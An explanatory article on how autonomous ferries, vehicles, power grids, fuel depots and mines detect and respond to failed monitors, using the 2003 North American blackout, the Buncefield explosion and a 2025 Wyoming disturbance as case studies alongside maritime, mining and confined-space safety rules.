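# How autonomous ships, vehicles and facilities operate when monitoring fails

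## What does monitoring do, and what is lost when it fails?

Automated ships, driverless vehicles, drones and industrial plants all depend on monitors, which are any sensors, self-checks, alarms, safety devices or people whose job is to detect that something is going wrong. A smoke detector is a monitor, and so is the lookout on a ship's bridge. Monitors break, drift out of adjustment and lose power, and people sometimes switch them off, so operators and regulators need rules for running a system, or stopping it, while one of its monitors is not working.

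Shipping has some of the newest of these rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, with effect from 1 July, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)* page. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is non-mandatory and applies only to cargo ships, but its definitions are useful well beyond cargo ships.

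The example used here is an invented small electric ferry that carries passengers across a harbour with no crew on board. Radar and cameras detect other boats, swimmers and quays. Sensors in the motors and batteries measure temperature, current and charge. A navigation computer plots the route and steers. A separate collision-avoidance system, with its own short-range sensors, reverses the thrusters if anything comes within ten metres of the bow. An operator follows the crossing over a mobile link and can take over. The operator works in a remote operations centre, a place away from the vessel from which people watch or control it.

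One such craft is the milliAmpere1, a five-metre research vessel used as the test platform in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025). It carries radar, lidar (laser ranging), and visible-light and infrared cameras, and has a 5G link to a control laboratory on shore. It normally moves at two knots, about a metre per second, and slows to one knot when it meets an anomaly. Researchers in Kiel are using a similarly equipped test ship, the MS Wavelab, to work towards an autonomous ferry. According to *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* (2024), the ship still had a captain on board because the law did not yet permit autonomous operation.

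### Four jobs of monitoring

The ferry detects its surroundings with radar and cameras. If the radar stops, the cameras still pick out boats by daylight, but they measure distance less accurately and detect almost nothing in fog. If the cameras stop, the radar still measures the range and speed of a steel hull, but the echo from a swimmer or a low kayak may be lost among the waves. If both stop, the navigation computer still has the ferry's position from satellites and the quays from its chart, so it can hold the ferry in place or bring it slowly to a known berth, but it cannot detect whether anyone is in the way. The water around the ferry is then a blind area, meaning a space, or a part of the system's own state, that no working monitor covers.

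Blind areas also occur when every device works. On the Kiel Fjord, a passing container ship can hide whatever lies behind it, so *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* assumes that autonomous ships will broadcast to one another what their sensors detect. For road vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses "operational safety" for hazards that arise without any system fault, such as a missed detection, fog, or sunlight in the camera, and "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctions.

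If the ferry loses its motor and battery sensors instead, it still crosses the harbour as before, but without warning of faults in those systems. A motor that loses its cooling then runs until it stops, perhaps in the middle of the fairway. With working sensors, the computer would have reduced power and headed for the quay. IMO defines monitoring in roughly this sense, as the use of measurements and analysis to understand the condition of the ship and its systems. Checks on the machine's own condition also matter because each automated function works only within certain limits. A computer that cannot determine the health of its radar or the height of the waves has no basis for deciding that it should stop.

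The operator ashore is a supervisor, meaning a person or independent system that watches an automated system and can intervene. When an uncrewed craft loses communication with the people responsible for it, which operators call lost link, it keeps all its sensors. The ferry could still finish its crossing and avoid other boats, but it could not deal with a collapsed passenger, or with a police launch waving traffic away from a regatta, unless somebody had programmed it to. How much the loss matters depends on what the supervisor was able to do. The ferry's operator can steer. The Commission's rules for fully automated road vehicles forbid the remote operator to drive, but allow them to ask the vehicle to stop, confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while standing still, or have it move to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h. Losing this kind of supervisor matters less when the vehicle is driving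 normally than when it has stopped and needs permission to continue.

The collision-avoidance system triggers a safety action without waiting for the navigation computer or the operator to agree. It is valuable because it is independent. If it relied on the ferry's main radar, a radar failure would disable both the steering and the safeguard against bad steering. Engineers call that a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several supposedly separate protections. Removing the collision-avoidance system would not affect an ordinary crossing. The maintenance site Reliabilityweb describes a similar industrial safeguard, a device that shuts down a steam or gas turbine when it spins too fast. The device's failure alone may not matter, but if the load on the turbine then drops suddenly, the turbine accelerates and may throw its blades.

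### How a monitor fails, and why

A silent monitor gives no output, as when a camera picture goes black or a radar stops sending. If the device normally reports all the time, the gap is a sign of trouble. Designers use this in the heartbeat, a signal that a device sends at fixed intervals and whose absence counts as a fault. An alarm that sounds only in an emergency gives no such sign, because until then it is silent whether or not it works.

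A frozen monitor keeps showing an old value. The motor temperature reads 61 degrees, as it did twenty minutes ago, and the number looks normal. A frozen video image is worse, because an operator looking at a picture thirty seconds old may see open water where there is now a rowing boat. At two knots, the ferry covers about thirty metres in that time.

The third possibility is that a monitor delivers fresh, plausible readings that are wrong. Suppose a knock has turned the radar by five degrees. A boat 200 metres away then appears about 17 metres to one side of its true position, which is enough to steer the ferry towards the boat. Tests that check only whether the radar is switched on and sending data would not detect the error.

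Any of these can start with a breakdown, with a bypass (the deliberate disabling of a safety device or alarm, for example for maintenance or a test) or with an attack. On the ferry they might look like this:

| | Breakdown | Bypass | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Salt water gets into a connector and the camera feed stops | A technician pulls the fuse of the collision-avoidance system to test the thrusters | An intruder jams the link to shore |
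| Frozen | A program hangs and keeps sending the last motor temperature | A technician fixes a sensor input at a normal value so that a test can run | An intruder replays ten minutes of recorded video |
| Confidently wrong | A knock turns the radar on its mount | A technician raises an alarm limit to stop false alarms | An intruder transmits false satellite positions |

The cause of a monitoring failure affects what other people can expect. Breakdowns tend to affect one part at a time, unless the parts share a power supply or a cable. After a bypass, at least one person knows that the monitor is off, but the next shift may not. IMO's term "systematic failure", an event that follows from inadequate work processes, would fit a forgotten bypass. An attacker may disable several monitors together, and has every reason to show a false reading that looks normal rather than a blank screen. IMO lists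 cyber incidents beside component damage among the hazards that a risk assessment should cover, but the usual calculations for random failures do not work for attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst time.

A wrong reading does not always justify stopping. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which deals with cars that park themselves, addresses cars that only appear to have left their permitted area, for instance because of a brief error in measured position. Such a car may continue as soon as it is confirmed to be inside the area, but a car with recognised damage must go directly to a safe stop. The permission to continue depends on a later reading correcting the earlier one, which would not happen if the error persisted and nothing contradicted it.

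### Degraded states, fallback states and safe stops

Whether the ferry may continue without a monitor depends on its operational envelope, the stated conditions and limits within which the whole system may operate. The envelope might require the ferry to stay in this one harbour, with wind below ten metres per second, a working link to shore, and either clear visibility or both radar and cameras working. Each individual system has its own narrower limits, which engineers call its operational design domain. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* describes the envelope as the design domain extended to include the configuration of the whole system, the changes from one state to another, and the division of tasks between people and automation.

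If the cameras fail on a clear morning, the ferry is in a degraded state, meaning that something has failed or left its design range but the system as a whole is still inside its operational envelope. The ferry may continue, perhaps more slowly. Slowing down would be a compensating measure, a temporary substitute for the missing monitor, as would adding a human watch or reducing the operating area. If fog then comes in, the ferry has neither clear visibility nor both of its sensors, so it has left the envelope and should enter a fallback state, which its designers chose in advance for when it can no longer stay inside. It might hold its position or return to the nearest quay.

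IMO's Code is not quite consistent about degraded states. It defines normal operation as anything within the envelope and a degraded state as a deviation in normal operation, but also places degraded states within the envelope. The practical boundary is clear enough, since leaving the envelope calls for a fallback state. IMO also defines an "unsafe state", which includes a system operating outside its envelope because of faults without having reached a fallback state. An unnoticed monitor failure can lead directly to an unsafe state, because the move into fallback begins when something reports that the limits no longer hold, and the failed monitor may be what should have reported it.

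The equivalent of the fallback state for road vehicles is the minimal risk condition. It is usually a stable stop in the least dangerous place within reach, though the European Commission's legal definition requires only a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, shows how much the right stop varies. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt on the spot.

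The term has drawn criticism for covering too much. An analyst writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed ranking the possible stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE submitted a proposal on reporting failures to reach what the UN drafters now call a "mitigated risk condition". According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE's rationale was that the regulatory text neither requires a report when a vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, nor defines an unsafe place.

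A vessel usually needs power to stay in place. A ferry that shuts off its thrusters in a current of half a knot drifts about 150 metres in ten minutes, and could drift into the path of a ship. This makes it harder to apply fail-safe design, in which a failure puts the system into its safer condition. In a lorry's brakes, for example, springs press the brakes on and air pressure holds them off, so a burst hose stops the vehicle. For a thruster in a busy harbour, neither "on" nor "off" is reliably safer. Such equipment has to be fail-operational, meaning able to keep working safely after a fault, and this is usually achieved through duplication. A hull with four steerable thrusters, like that of milliAmpere1, may still be able to hold its position with three, provided that something detects which thruster has failed.

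### Why losing a monitor differs from losing an engine

When a ferry's collision-avoidance system fails, the ferry keeps its speed and course and the passengers arrive on time. This makes the failure harder to notice than an engine failure, which passengers and the operator can detect because the ferry slows. The failure does harm only if something else also goes wrong, such as the navigation computer overlooking a boat, and by then it is too late to repair the collision-avoidance system.

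A failure is hidden when the equipment is usually on standby, or when its normal output looks the same whether it works or not. This can be true of engines as well as monitors. A spare engine that nobody has started for a month can fail unnoticed, just as an alarm can. By contrast, the failure of a radar that constantly feeds the steering shows up quickly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ferry's navigation computer overlooks a boat on one crossing in a thousand, and that its collision-avoidance system also breaks down once in a thousand crossings. If staff confirm before each departure that the collision-avoidance system works, both failures happen on the same crossing about once in a million crossings. If the system is already broken at departure, the chance of meeting an overlooked boat without protection is one in a thousand on every crossing until somebody finds out. With a test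 every 200 crossings, a breakdown goes unnoticed for about 100 crossings on average. The system is then out of action roughly a tenth of the time, and the ferry meets an overlooked boat without protection on about one crossing in ten thousand.

All of these figures assume that the two failures are independent. Fog makes the navigation computer more likely to overlook a boat, and it may also blind the collision-avoidance system's short-range sensors. The true risk is then higher than the multiplication gives, even on a ferry whose staff test everything before departure.

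## How does anyone notice that a monitor has stopped working?

The risk from a hidden failure depends on how long it stays hidden. Crashed alarm software is hard to notice because a screen with no alarms can also mean that all is well. Operators on the North American power grid in 2003 and at an English fuel depot in 2005 relied on alarms that could no longer sound, and in both cases there had been earlier signs of trouble.

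### The blackout of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, ran its high-voltage lines from a control room where computers collected grid measurements and raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a voltage went outside its limits. The operators could not watch thousands of readings at once, so they relied on the alarms to learn of changes. The last valid alarm came in at about 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official investigation. The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data queued behind that event until the buffers overflowed.

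The rest of the system still collected correct measurements and passed them on to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known that the alarms had stopped working, they could have checked the displays by hand, although this is slow. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself.

The company's computer staff knew about part of the problem. From 14:20, several remote terminals stopped working, and each automatically paged an engineer. At 14:41 the main server that ran the alarm program failed, and a backup server took over. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the computer staff, who started repairs without telling the control room. When they restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics correctly showed every program running, but the alarm program was producing no alarms. The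 staff did not check with the operators, and first heard of an alarm problem when an operator told them at 15:42.

Signs also appeared in the control room. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took as long as 59. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last recorded values, and the task force found no indication that anyone noticed.

Several people outside FirstEnergy's control room called to report problems. At 14:27 a 345-kilovolt line touched a tree, disconnected and reconnected. The neighbouring company AEP saw this at its own end of the line and called five minutes later. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm or log entry for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A nuclear plant called about what looked like line failures nearby, and two regional grid coordinators, MISO and PJM, called about possible overloads. The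 operators judged these calls against their own out-of-date information, so the failed alarm system also made them doubt callers whose instruments were working.

Between 15:05 and 15:42 FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines to overgrown trees. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. By the time an operator reported the alarm fault, the control room had been without alarms for about 88 minutes. Staff then discussed a full restart, the only repair that would have worked, but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information until the restart finished.

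MISO was supposed to provide a second check with a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture. The program normally ran automatically every five minutes, but an analyst had switched off the automatic runs to trace a data error and went to lunch after forgetting to switch them back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but more data problems followed, and the program was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. The trouble at MISO was unrelated to the software fault at FirstEnergy, but the two overlapped for nearly two hours.

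The wider collapse began about two minutes after MISO's tool recovered. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* says the trigger was the loss of another FirstEnergy line, Sammis-Star, which cut the path for power from eastern into northern Ohio. Some 50 million people lost electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The newspaper's *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented this by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

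NERC, the grid's reliability body, rejected the alarm program as the explanation in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. There is a good case for this view, since the alarm program had failed before, the trees had been growing for years, and FirstEnergy did not routinely study whether its grid could survive the loss of another line. Still, working alarms would have reported the first lost line at 15:05, an hour before the collapse.

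### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, could hold six million litres of petrol and had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the level on a control-room screen and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. Above those levels, a switch independent of the gauge was meant to close the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm. The tank began filling on the evening of 10 December. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* reports that the gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning. The displayed level stopped rising, so none of the gauge's three alarms could sound. The supervisors were used to relying on the alarms, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

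By 05:37, two and a half hours later, petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The independent switch had also failed. A cloud of vapour spread beyond the site and exploded just after six, probably when the fire pump started. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, who never properly identified the cause. Each fix left no sign of the fault, and the supervisors did not enter the failures in the electronic defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

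The switch had a different problem, which was that its test lever could disable it. The lever was horizontal in normal use, and raising it simulated a full tank. The lower position was meant for tanks where the switch guarded against a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it, so after each periodic test the lever could stay in the lower position or drop into it. The staff had tested the switch and believed that it worked. In the terms of the previous section, the tank had one frozen monitor and one silent one, the switch. Because the switch was on standby, its silence looked normal.

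A court later convicted five companies, including the switch's designer and its installer. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their fines and costs at almost £10 million.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

The simplest method is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals, such as every second. The receiver restarts a timer whenever a message arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver treats the monitor as failed, whatever stopped the messages, and raises an alarm or moves the system into its fallback state.

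A watchdog timer is a small, separate circuit that detects when a machine's main program has hung. It counts down from, say, two seconds, and the program resets the count every time it completes a round of work. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero, and the circuit restarts the computer or cuts power to the machine's motor. The circuit has to be separate because a hung program cannot report its own failure.

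A heartbeat signal shows only that the component sending it is running. At FirstEnergy, the server failures triggered automatic pages, and diagnostics after the restart confirmed that each program was running. A heartbeat from the server would have resumed at 15:08 even though the alarms still did not work. A better check is to feed a harmless test event into the start of the alarm chain every minute and confirm that the matching message reaches the operator's screen. On 14 August, this would have exposed the stalled program within a minute or two. The warning would also have had to go to the operators, because the computer staff had already received several warnings and had not passed them on.

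When a heartbeat goes missing, the receiver cannot distinguish a failed sender from a failed link. If two computers back each other up and the link between them breaks, each may respond as if the other had failed and take control, a condition engineers call "split-brain". PJM (2025) included protection against split-brain and "robust heartbeat protocols" among its lessons from a communication failure between control centres that cut off monitoring and control. Switching to a backup also remains a source of trouble, and one of the two new lessons in NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) concerns a failover in a control system.

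### How many missed beats should stop a vehicle?

Radio links often lose messages, so a vehicle that stopped at the first missing heartbeat would hardly move. Waiting longer avoids needless stops, but the vehicle then travels further without supervision when the link has actually failed.

A car might receive a heartbeat every second and start braking after three misses, counting a beat as missed only when the next one is due. It would start braking three seconds after the link failed if the failure came just before a beat was due, and four seconds after if it came just after a beat had arrived. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), the car would travel between 42 and 56 metres in that time. Braking at five metres per second squared would add about 20 metres.

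Suppose a working link loses 1% of beats, each independently. The chance of losing three particular beats in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At one beat a second, that causes a false stop about once every million seconds, or roughly every 12 days. This might be acceptable for one car, but a fleet of 1,000 cars running around the clock would have about 86 false stops a day.

| Misses before stopping | Distance before reacting | False stops, one car | False stops, 1,000 cars |
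|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28–42 m | One in about 3 hours | About 8,600 a day |
| 3 | 42–56 m | One in about 12 days | About 86 a day |
| 4 | 56–70 m | One in about 3 years | Just under one a day |

On these assumptions a fourth miss is cheap. It costs 14 metres and removes 99% of the false stops.

On real links, though, losses usually come in bursts. A car that drives behind a building or switches phone masts loses several beats in a row. Suppose the link still loses 1% of beats overall, but after any lost beat the next one has a 50% chance of being lost too. A burst then lasts two beats on average, so bursts start about once every 200 seconds, and a quarter of them reach three beats. The car now stops falsely about every 13 minutes instead of every 12 days. Waiting for a fourth miss only halves the number of false stops, and it adds the same distance as before to how far the car travels before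 stopping.

An operator who sets the limit from the average loss rate can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. It is safer to record how long interruptions last on the actual route and set the limit from that. A second radio link over a different network also helps, provided the two links do not rely on the same mast. Operators can also reduce speed at the first miss and stop only after several. At half the speed, each extra second of waiting adds seven metres of travel.

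### Circuits that carry current while all is well

For simple devices, a heartbeat can be a steady electric current. A float switch on a tank can keep a circuit closed while the level is acceptable and open it when the level is too high. The shutdown valve stays open only while current flows, so a cut wire, loose connector or blown fuse shuts the plant down just as a full tank would. If the switch instead closes the circuit to raise an alarm, a cut wire prevents the alarm from sounding.

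Instruments that send a measurement can use a similar method. In a common industrial standard, a current of 4 milliamperes represents the bottom of the measuring range and 20 milliamperes the top. Zero current therefore cannot be a reading, so the receiver can recognise a broken wire at once.

This design covers only faults that interrupt the current. If the switch's contacts weld together, or somebody connects a wire across them, the current continues whatever the level does. At Buncefield, a lever stopped the switch from responding, and that kind of fault need not interrupt the current either. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that prevented the lever from going below the horizontal.

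### Time stamps

A frozen value passes both of these checks, since the display still receives a number and the circuit still carries current. To detect one, the receiver needs the time the device took the measurement. If every reading includes that time, the display can calculate the reading's age and mark anything too old as missing. On the harbour ferry, the remote operator's screen might go grey once the picture is two seconds old.

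The sensor has to supply the timestamp for it to show whether a reading is current. If the display adds the time on arrival, a computer that keeps sending the same old temperature appears up to date. FirstEnergy's paper charts had the same weakness, because the paper kept moving and the old value was always plotted beside the current time. Sensor timestamps alone don't prevent deliberate deception, since an intruder who replays recorded video can also alter its timestamps. The sensor has to sign each message cryptographically so that the receiver can detect changes.

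Age checks also make the system depend on its clocks. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) describes a grid company that replaced a failed satellite clock, configured the time service wrongly, and lost all monitoring and control as a result. NERC advises verifying the date and time after any such change and testing the time system for single points of failure. Many clocks get the time from navigation satellites, so interference with those signals can disturb time stamps as well as positions.

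### Cross-checks between unlike sensors

None of these methods catches a sensor whose readings are up to date and plausible but wrong. Detecting that error requires comparing the readings with another source of information.

At Buncefield, the flow in the pipeline offered a way to check the tank gauge. Petrol was arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour for much of the night, enough to fill about 1.5% of Tank 912's capacity every ten minutes if all of it went there. If the gauge showed no change for ten minutes, either it was wrong or petrol was going somewhere else, and both possibilities were worth investigating. The supervisors could not easily make this comparison because they had no direct reading of the flow. They did not know that it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

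Accounts differ on whether software at the Buncefield depot could have detected the gauge failure for the operators. The Competent Authority's investigators wrote that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a function already installed at the depot that compared a tank's actual movement with the intended movement entered by operators. By its account, the function was not set up correctly for Tank 912, and the operators had not been using it properly. Either way, a check that needs manual set-up for every delivery will sometimes be missing when it is needed. It may also give false alarms, since a tank's level can properly stay steady while a pipeline fills it and lorries draw from it.

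Automated vehicles can continuously compare sensors that measure the same thing. Suppose a knock has turned a ferry's radar by five degrees, and both the radar and the cameras give a bearing to each nearby boat. If random error normally makes the two bearings differ by about two degrees, a five-degree difference for a single boat might be chance. But the average over 16 independent sightings should have a random error of only half a degree, so an average difference of five degrees is very unlikely to be chance. Software can keep a running average and report a fault when it passes a limit. Averaging over more sightings gives fewer false reports but takes longer to reveal a real fault.

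The comparison shows that the two sensors disagree, but not which one is faulty. A third source can help identify the faulty sensor, such as the quay, whose true bearing the ferry can calculate from its chart and position. The sensors also need to be of different types. Two identical cameras agree in fog because neither detects anything, and two computers that use the same faulty chart will both place the quay wrongly.

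Cross-checking can also introduce new failures. A state estimator compares thousands of measurements with a model of the grid, and it cannot produce a solution when the two conflict too much. One of MISO's problems in 2003 was that its model still showed a line as working after it had disconnected. NERC counted ten significant losses of such analysis tools in 2024, up from six in 2023, and said the main contributor was how companies modelled neighbouring grids. Companies had extended their models to cover more of the grid outside their own areas, which also brought in more bad data.

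People can also provide cross-checks. AEP's telephone call at 14:32 provided a correct, independent measurement of a FirstEnergy line. It failed as a check because the operator had no rule for what to do when a caller and the screen disagreed. If there had been a rule to doubt the screen in any such conflict until somebody checked the line directly, following it would have taken a few minutes.

### Proof tests

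A device on standby, such as the switch at Buncefield, may have nothing to measure for years. Staff can find out whether it works only by triggering it, which engineers call a proof test.

The average time out of action follows from two numbers. Let λ be the rate at which the device fails and T the time between tests. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance that the device fails during one interval. The failure is about equally likely to come early or late, so on average the device is dead for half the interval before the next test reveals it. The average fraction of time out of action is therefore

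λ × T ÷ 2.

For a device that fails once per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.44%. The device is dead for that share of the time, an average of 38 hours a year, so there is about a 1 in 230 chance that it will be dead when an emergency happens. Monthly tests would reduce the figure to about 0.04%. The one-tenth given earlier for the ferry's collision-avoidance system comes from the same formula.

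The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, that repair is immediate (plants set separate limits on repair time), and that the device works afterwards. Suppose instead that the yearly test can detect only nine-tenths of failures, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the device after ten years. The undetectable tenth then adds another 0.0044 on average, almost doubling the total. The lever test at Buncefield had a gap of this kind. Raising the lever activated the alarm circuit without moving the tank's floating lid, so the test could not show whether a rising lid would operate the switch.

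A test can also leave the device disabled. Suppose this happens to the switch in one test in a hundred, and the fault lasts until the next test. The switch is then out of action an extra 1% of the time, more than double the 0.44% from ordinary failures. Testing more often does not reduce this figure, because the same mistake can happen in every test. A separate check after the test, to confirm that the device is back in its working position, does help. At Buncefield, this check would have required someone who knew what the padlock was for to look at the lever and see that the padlock was missing.

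### How often control rooms lose their monitoring today

NERC recorded 42 significant failures of computer systems in grid control rooms in 2024, up from 33 the year before, although the trend since 2020 was downward. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. None of the 42 led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer supply. From 2020 to 2024, the average outage lasted 77 minutes, not much less than the 88 minutes at FirstEnergy, and NERC calculated that the systems were available 99.992% of the time. Software faults were the largest cause of failure.

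Some of the 2024 failures occurred when operators in one control centre lost access to computers they were running in another, because the network connection failed or a software licence for it expired. After its own review, PJM advised keeping the servers in the same place as the operators.

The record suggests that a control room can cope with losing its view of the grid if staff know they have lost it. The grid usually stays stable for an hour, and staff can phone neighbouring operators and send people to substations. But the availability figure is based on reported events, so it leaves out alarm failures that nobody noticed.

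On 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp was about to take a major line in Wyoming out of service for planned work. Its operators first consulted a program that simulates the loss of each important component in turn and flags dangerous results, and they found no violations. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) explains that the operators were unaware that the program's alarm functions had not been enabled, and that wrong settings were masking the results. Following their usual practice, they had also raised the trigger point of an automatic protection scheme so that it would not act by accident during the switching.

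When the line went out of service, a parallel line disconnected within 0.4 seconds. Within six seconds, part of the regional grid had separated and collapsed. About 250,000 customers lost power, some for more than nine hours. FirstEnergy's operators had over an hour to discover that their alarms had failed, but PacifiCorp needed to discover its alarm failure before anyone opened the switch. A proof test could have revealed it by giving the software a case with a known violation and checking whether the alarm appeared.

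## Why is an unmonitored area treated as dangerous, and what does that rule cost?

Before the Wyoming blackout, PacifiCorp's operators took an empty list of violations as a sign that the grid was secure. Many safety rules forbid this by requiring people to treat a hazard as present until somebody has shown that it is absent, so a missing reading leads to the same precautions as a bad one. If the harbour ferry loses its cameras and radar, its operator must act as though a swimmer may be ahead, even though the water is probably empty.

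The rule works only after someone notices that information is missing. The delay it causes depends on the precaution. Slowing a car for a blind corner adds a few seconds, while cutting power to a coal-cutting machine stops production until someone repairs the monitor.

### Doubt about collisions at sea

Rule 5 of the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, using sight, hearing and all other available means to make a full appraisal of the risk of collision. If the crew are still unsure, Rule 7 requires them to assume the risk exists. A marine insurer's guide, North of England P&I Association's *Rule 7* (2016), reprints the wording, "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

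Suppose a ship's radar has picked up another vessel on only two sweeps, three seconds apart. At ten knots, the other vessel moves about 15 metres between sweeps. If each radar position is uncertain by 20 metres, the two echoes give almost no information about its course. Rule 7 requires the officer to treat the vessel as a collision risk, rather than assume it will pass clear, until further plotting shows whether it will.

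Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the vessel can take effective action and stop within a distance that suits the conditions. Visibility is the first factor listed for deciding that speed. Rule 19 covers fog and other restricted visibility, in which crews must adapt their speed to what they can see, according to the summary in IMO's *COLREG*. A crew that hears another vessel's fog signal apparently ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which the ship can keep its course, and stop if necessary. In the text published by the US Navigation Center, the only exception is "where it has been determined that a risk of collision does not exist", so a crew that has merely found no evidence of a risk must still slow down.

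Rule 19 does not require every ship in fog to stop, since a ship that is barely moving may be unable to steer. None of these rules gives a speed in knots either. An experienced officer can judge a safe speed without a set figure, but an automated ship needs a figure or a way to calculate one.

### Methane monitors and sealed areas in mines

Coal seams release methane, which can explode when it mixes with air. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a methane monitor on every machine that cuts or loads coal where miners are extracting it. The monitor must give a warning at 1.0% methane and cut the machine's power at 2.0%. It must also cut the power when it "is not operating properly", so a broken monitor stops the machine just as a 2.0% reading does.

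The 2.0% limit leaves a margin. Under the same regulations, 4.5% to 17% methane with enough oxygen in sealed parts of a mine is grounds for evacuating people. The margin is useful because a monitor takes time to reach a steady reading, and methane can rise and fall rapidly while a machine is cutting, as CDC's *Methane Detection and Monitoring* explains.

The rule for some non-coal mines is worded more narrowly than the coal rule. According to FindLaw's *Methane monitors (I–A mines)*, electrical equipment must shut down when a sensor loses power, and nobody may operate diesel equipment if the monitor is inoperative. The coal rule explicitly covers frozen and inaccurate monitors too, but an automatic shutdown can respond only to faults the electronics can detect. Staff must therefore calibrate coal-mine monitors with a known gas mixture at least once every 31 days.

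A strict rule about failed monitors can lead people to create blind areas on purpose. In mines, any fault in the methane monitor stops production. Kevin Stricklin, then the US official in charge of coal mine safety, warned in *Maintaining Methane Monitors in Permissible and Proper Operating Condition for Mining Equipment* (2010) that some operators had covered the sensor or "bridged out" the electrical parts that shut the machine down. The bulletin, which followed the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia that April, does not discuss the operators' motives, but lost production is an obvious one.

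The regulations also let mine operators avoid long-term monitoring of a closed-off area by building stronger walls. Miners close off worked-out areas with walls called seals, which must withstand an explosion on the other side. If the operator monitors the air behind a new seal and keeps it inert, so that it cannot explode, the seal must withstand at least 50 pounds per square inch (about 3.4 bar). If the operator does neither, the minimum is 120 pounds per square inch, 2.4 times as high, and it is higher still where an explosive mixture is likely to fill the whole area.

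Some worked-out areas stay open, with a ventilation system to carry methane away. If inspections cannot establish that the system is working effectively, the operator must seal the area, even if no one has found methane there.

### Testing a tank before anyone enters

Tanks, silos and sewers can contain too little oxygen, or a toxic gas, with no visible sign. The US workplace regulator, OSHA (2018), requires a permit system for any confined space that contains or could contain a hazardous atmosphere. Before anyone goes in, the employer must test the air for oxygen, then for flammable gases, then for toxic ones. If the employer cannot isolate the space, as in a long sewer, they must test as much as is feasible and then monitor the air continuously wherever people are working.

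OSHA counts the failure of monitoring equipment as an emergency if it could endanger the people inside a confined space. It also requires an attendant to stay outside the space and keep track of the people in it. An attendant who can no longer do this job effectively and safely must order everyone out, even if the air is still good.

Employers can overturn the presumption by removing the hazard and documenting how they know it is gone. The space then needs no permit as long as the hazard does not return. Blowing in fresh air does not count as removing a gas hazard, presumably because the gas can return when the fan stops.

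A test at the entrance may also miss gas further in. According to the trade magazine ISHN, where the air may lie in layers, tests have to cover four feet (about 1.2 metres) in the direction of travel and to each side, and the worker must move slowly enough for the instrument to respond before entering the next stretch. If the instrument takes 30 seconds, the worker can advance no more than 2.4 metres a minute. The worker's top speed depends on how far ahead the test reaches and how long it takes, and the same is true of a car approaching a blind bend.

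### Unknown space on a vehicle's map

Driverless vehicles often use an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into small squares and records whether each one contains an obstacle. If a laser pulse hits a wall 20 metres away, the software marks the squares along the pulse's path as free and the square at the wall as occupied. It has no information about the squares behind the wall. If the map allows only "free" and "occupied", the designer has to choose one for those squares, and "free" would let the vehicle drive into them at full speed.

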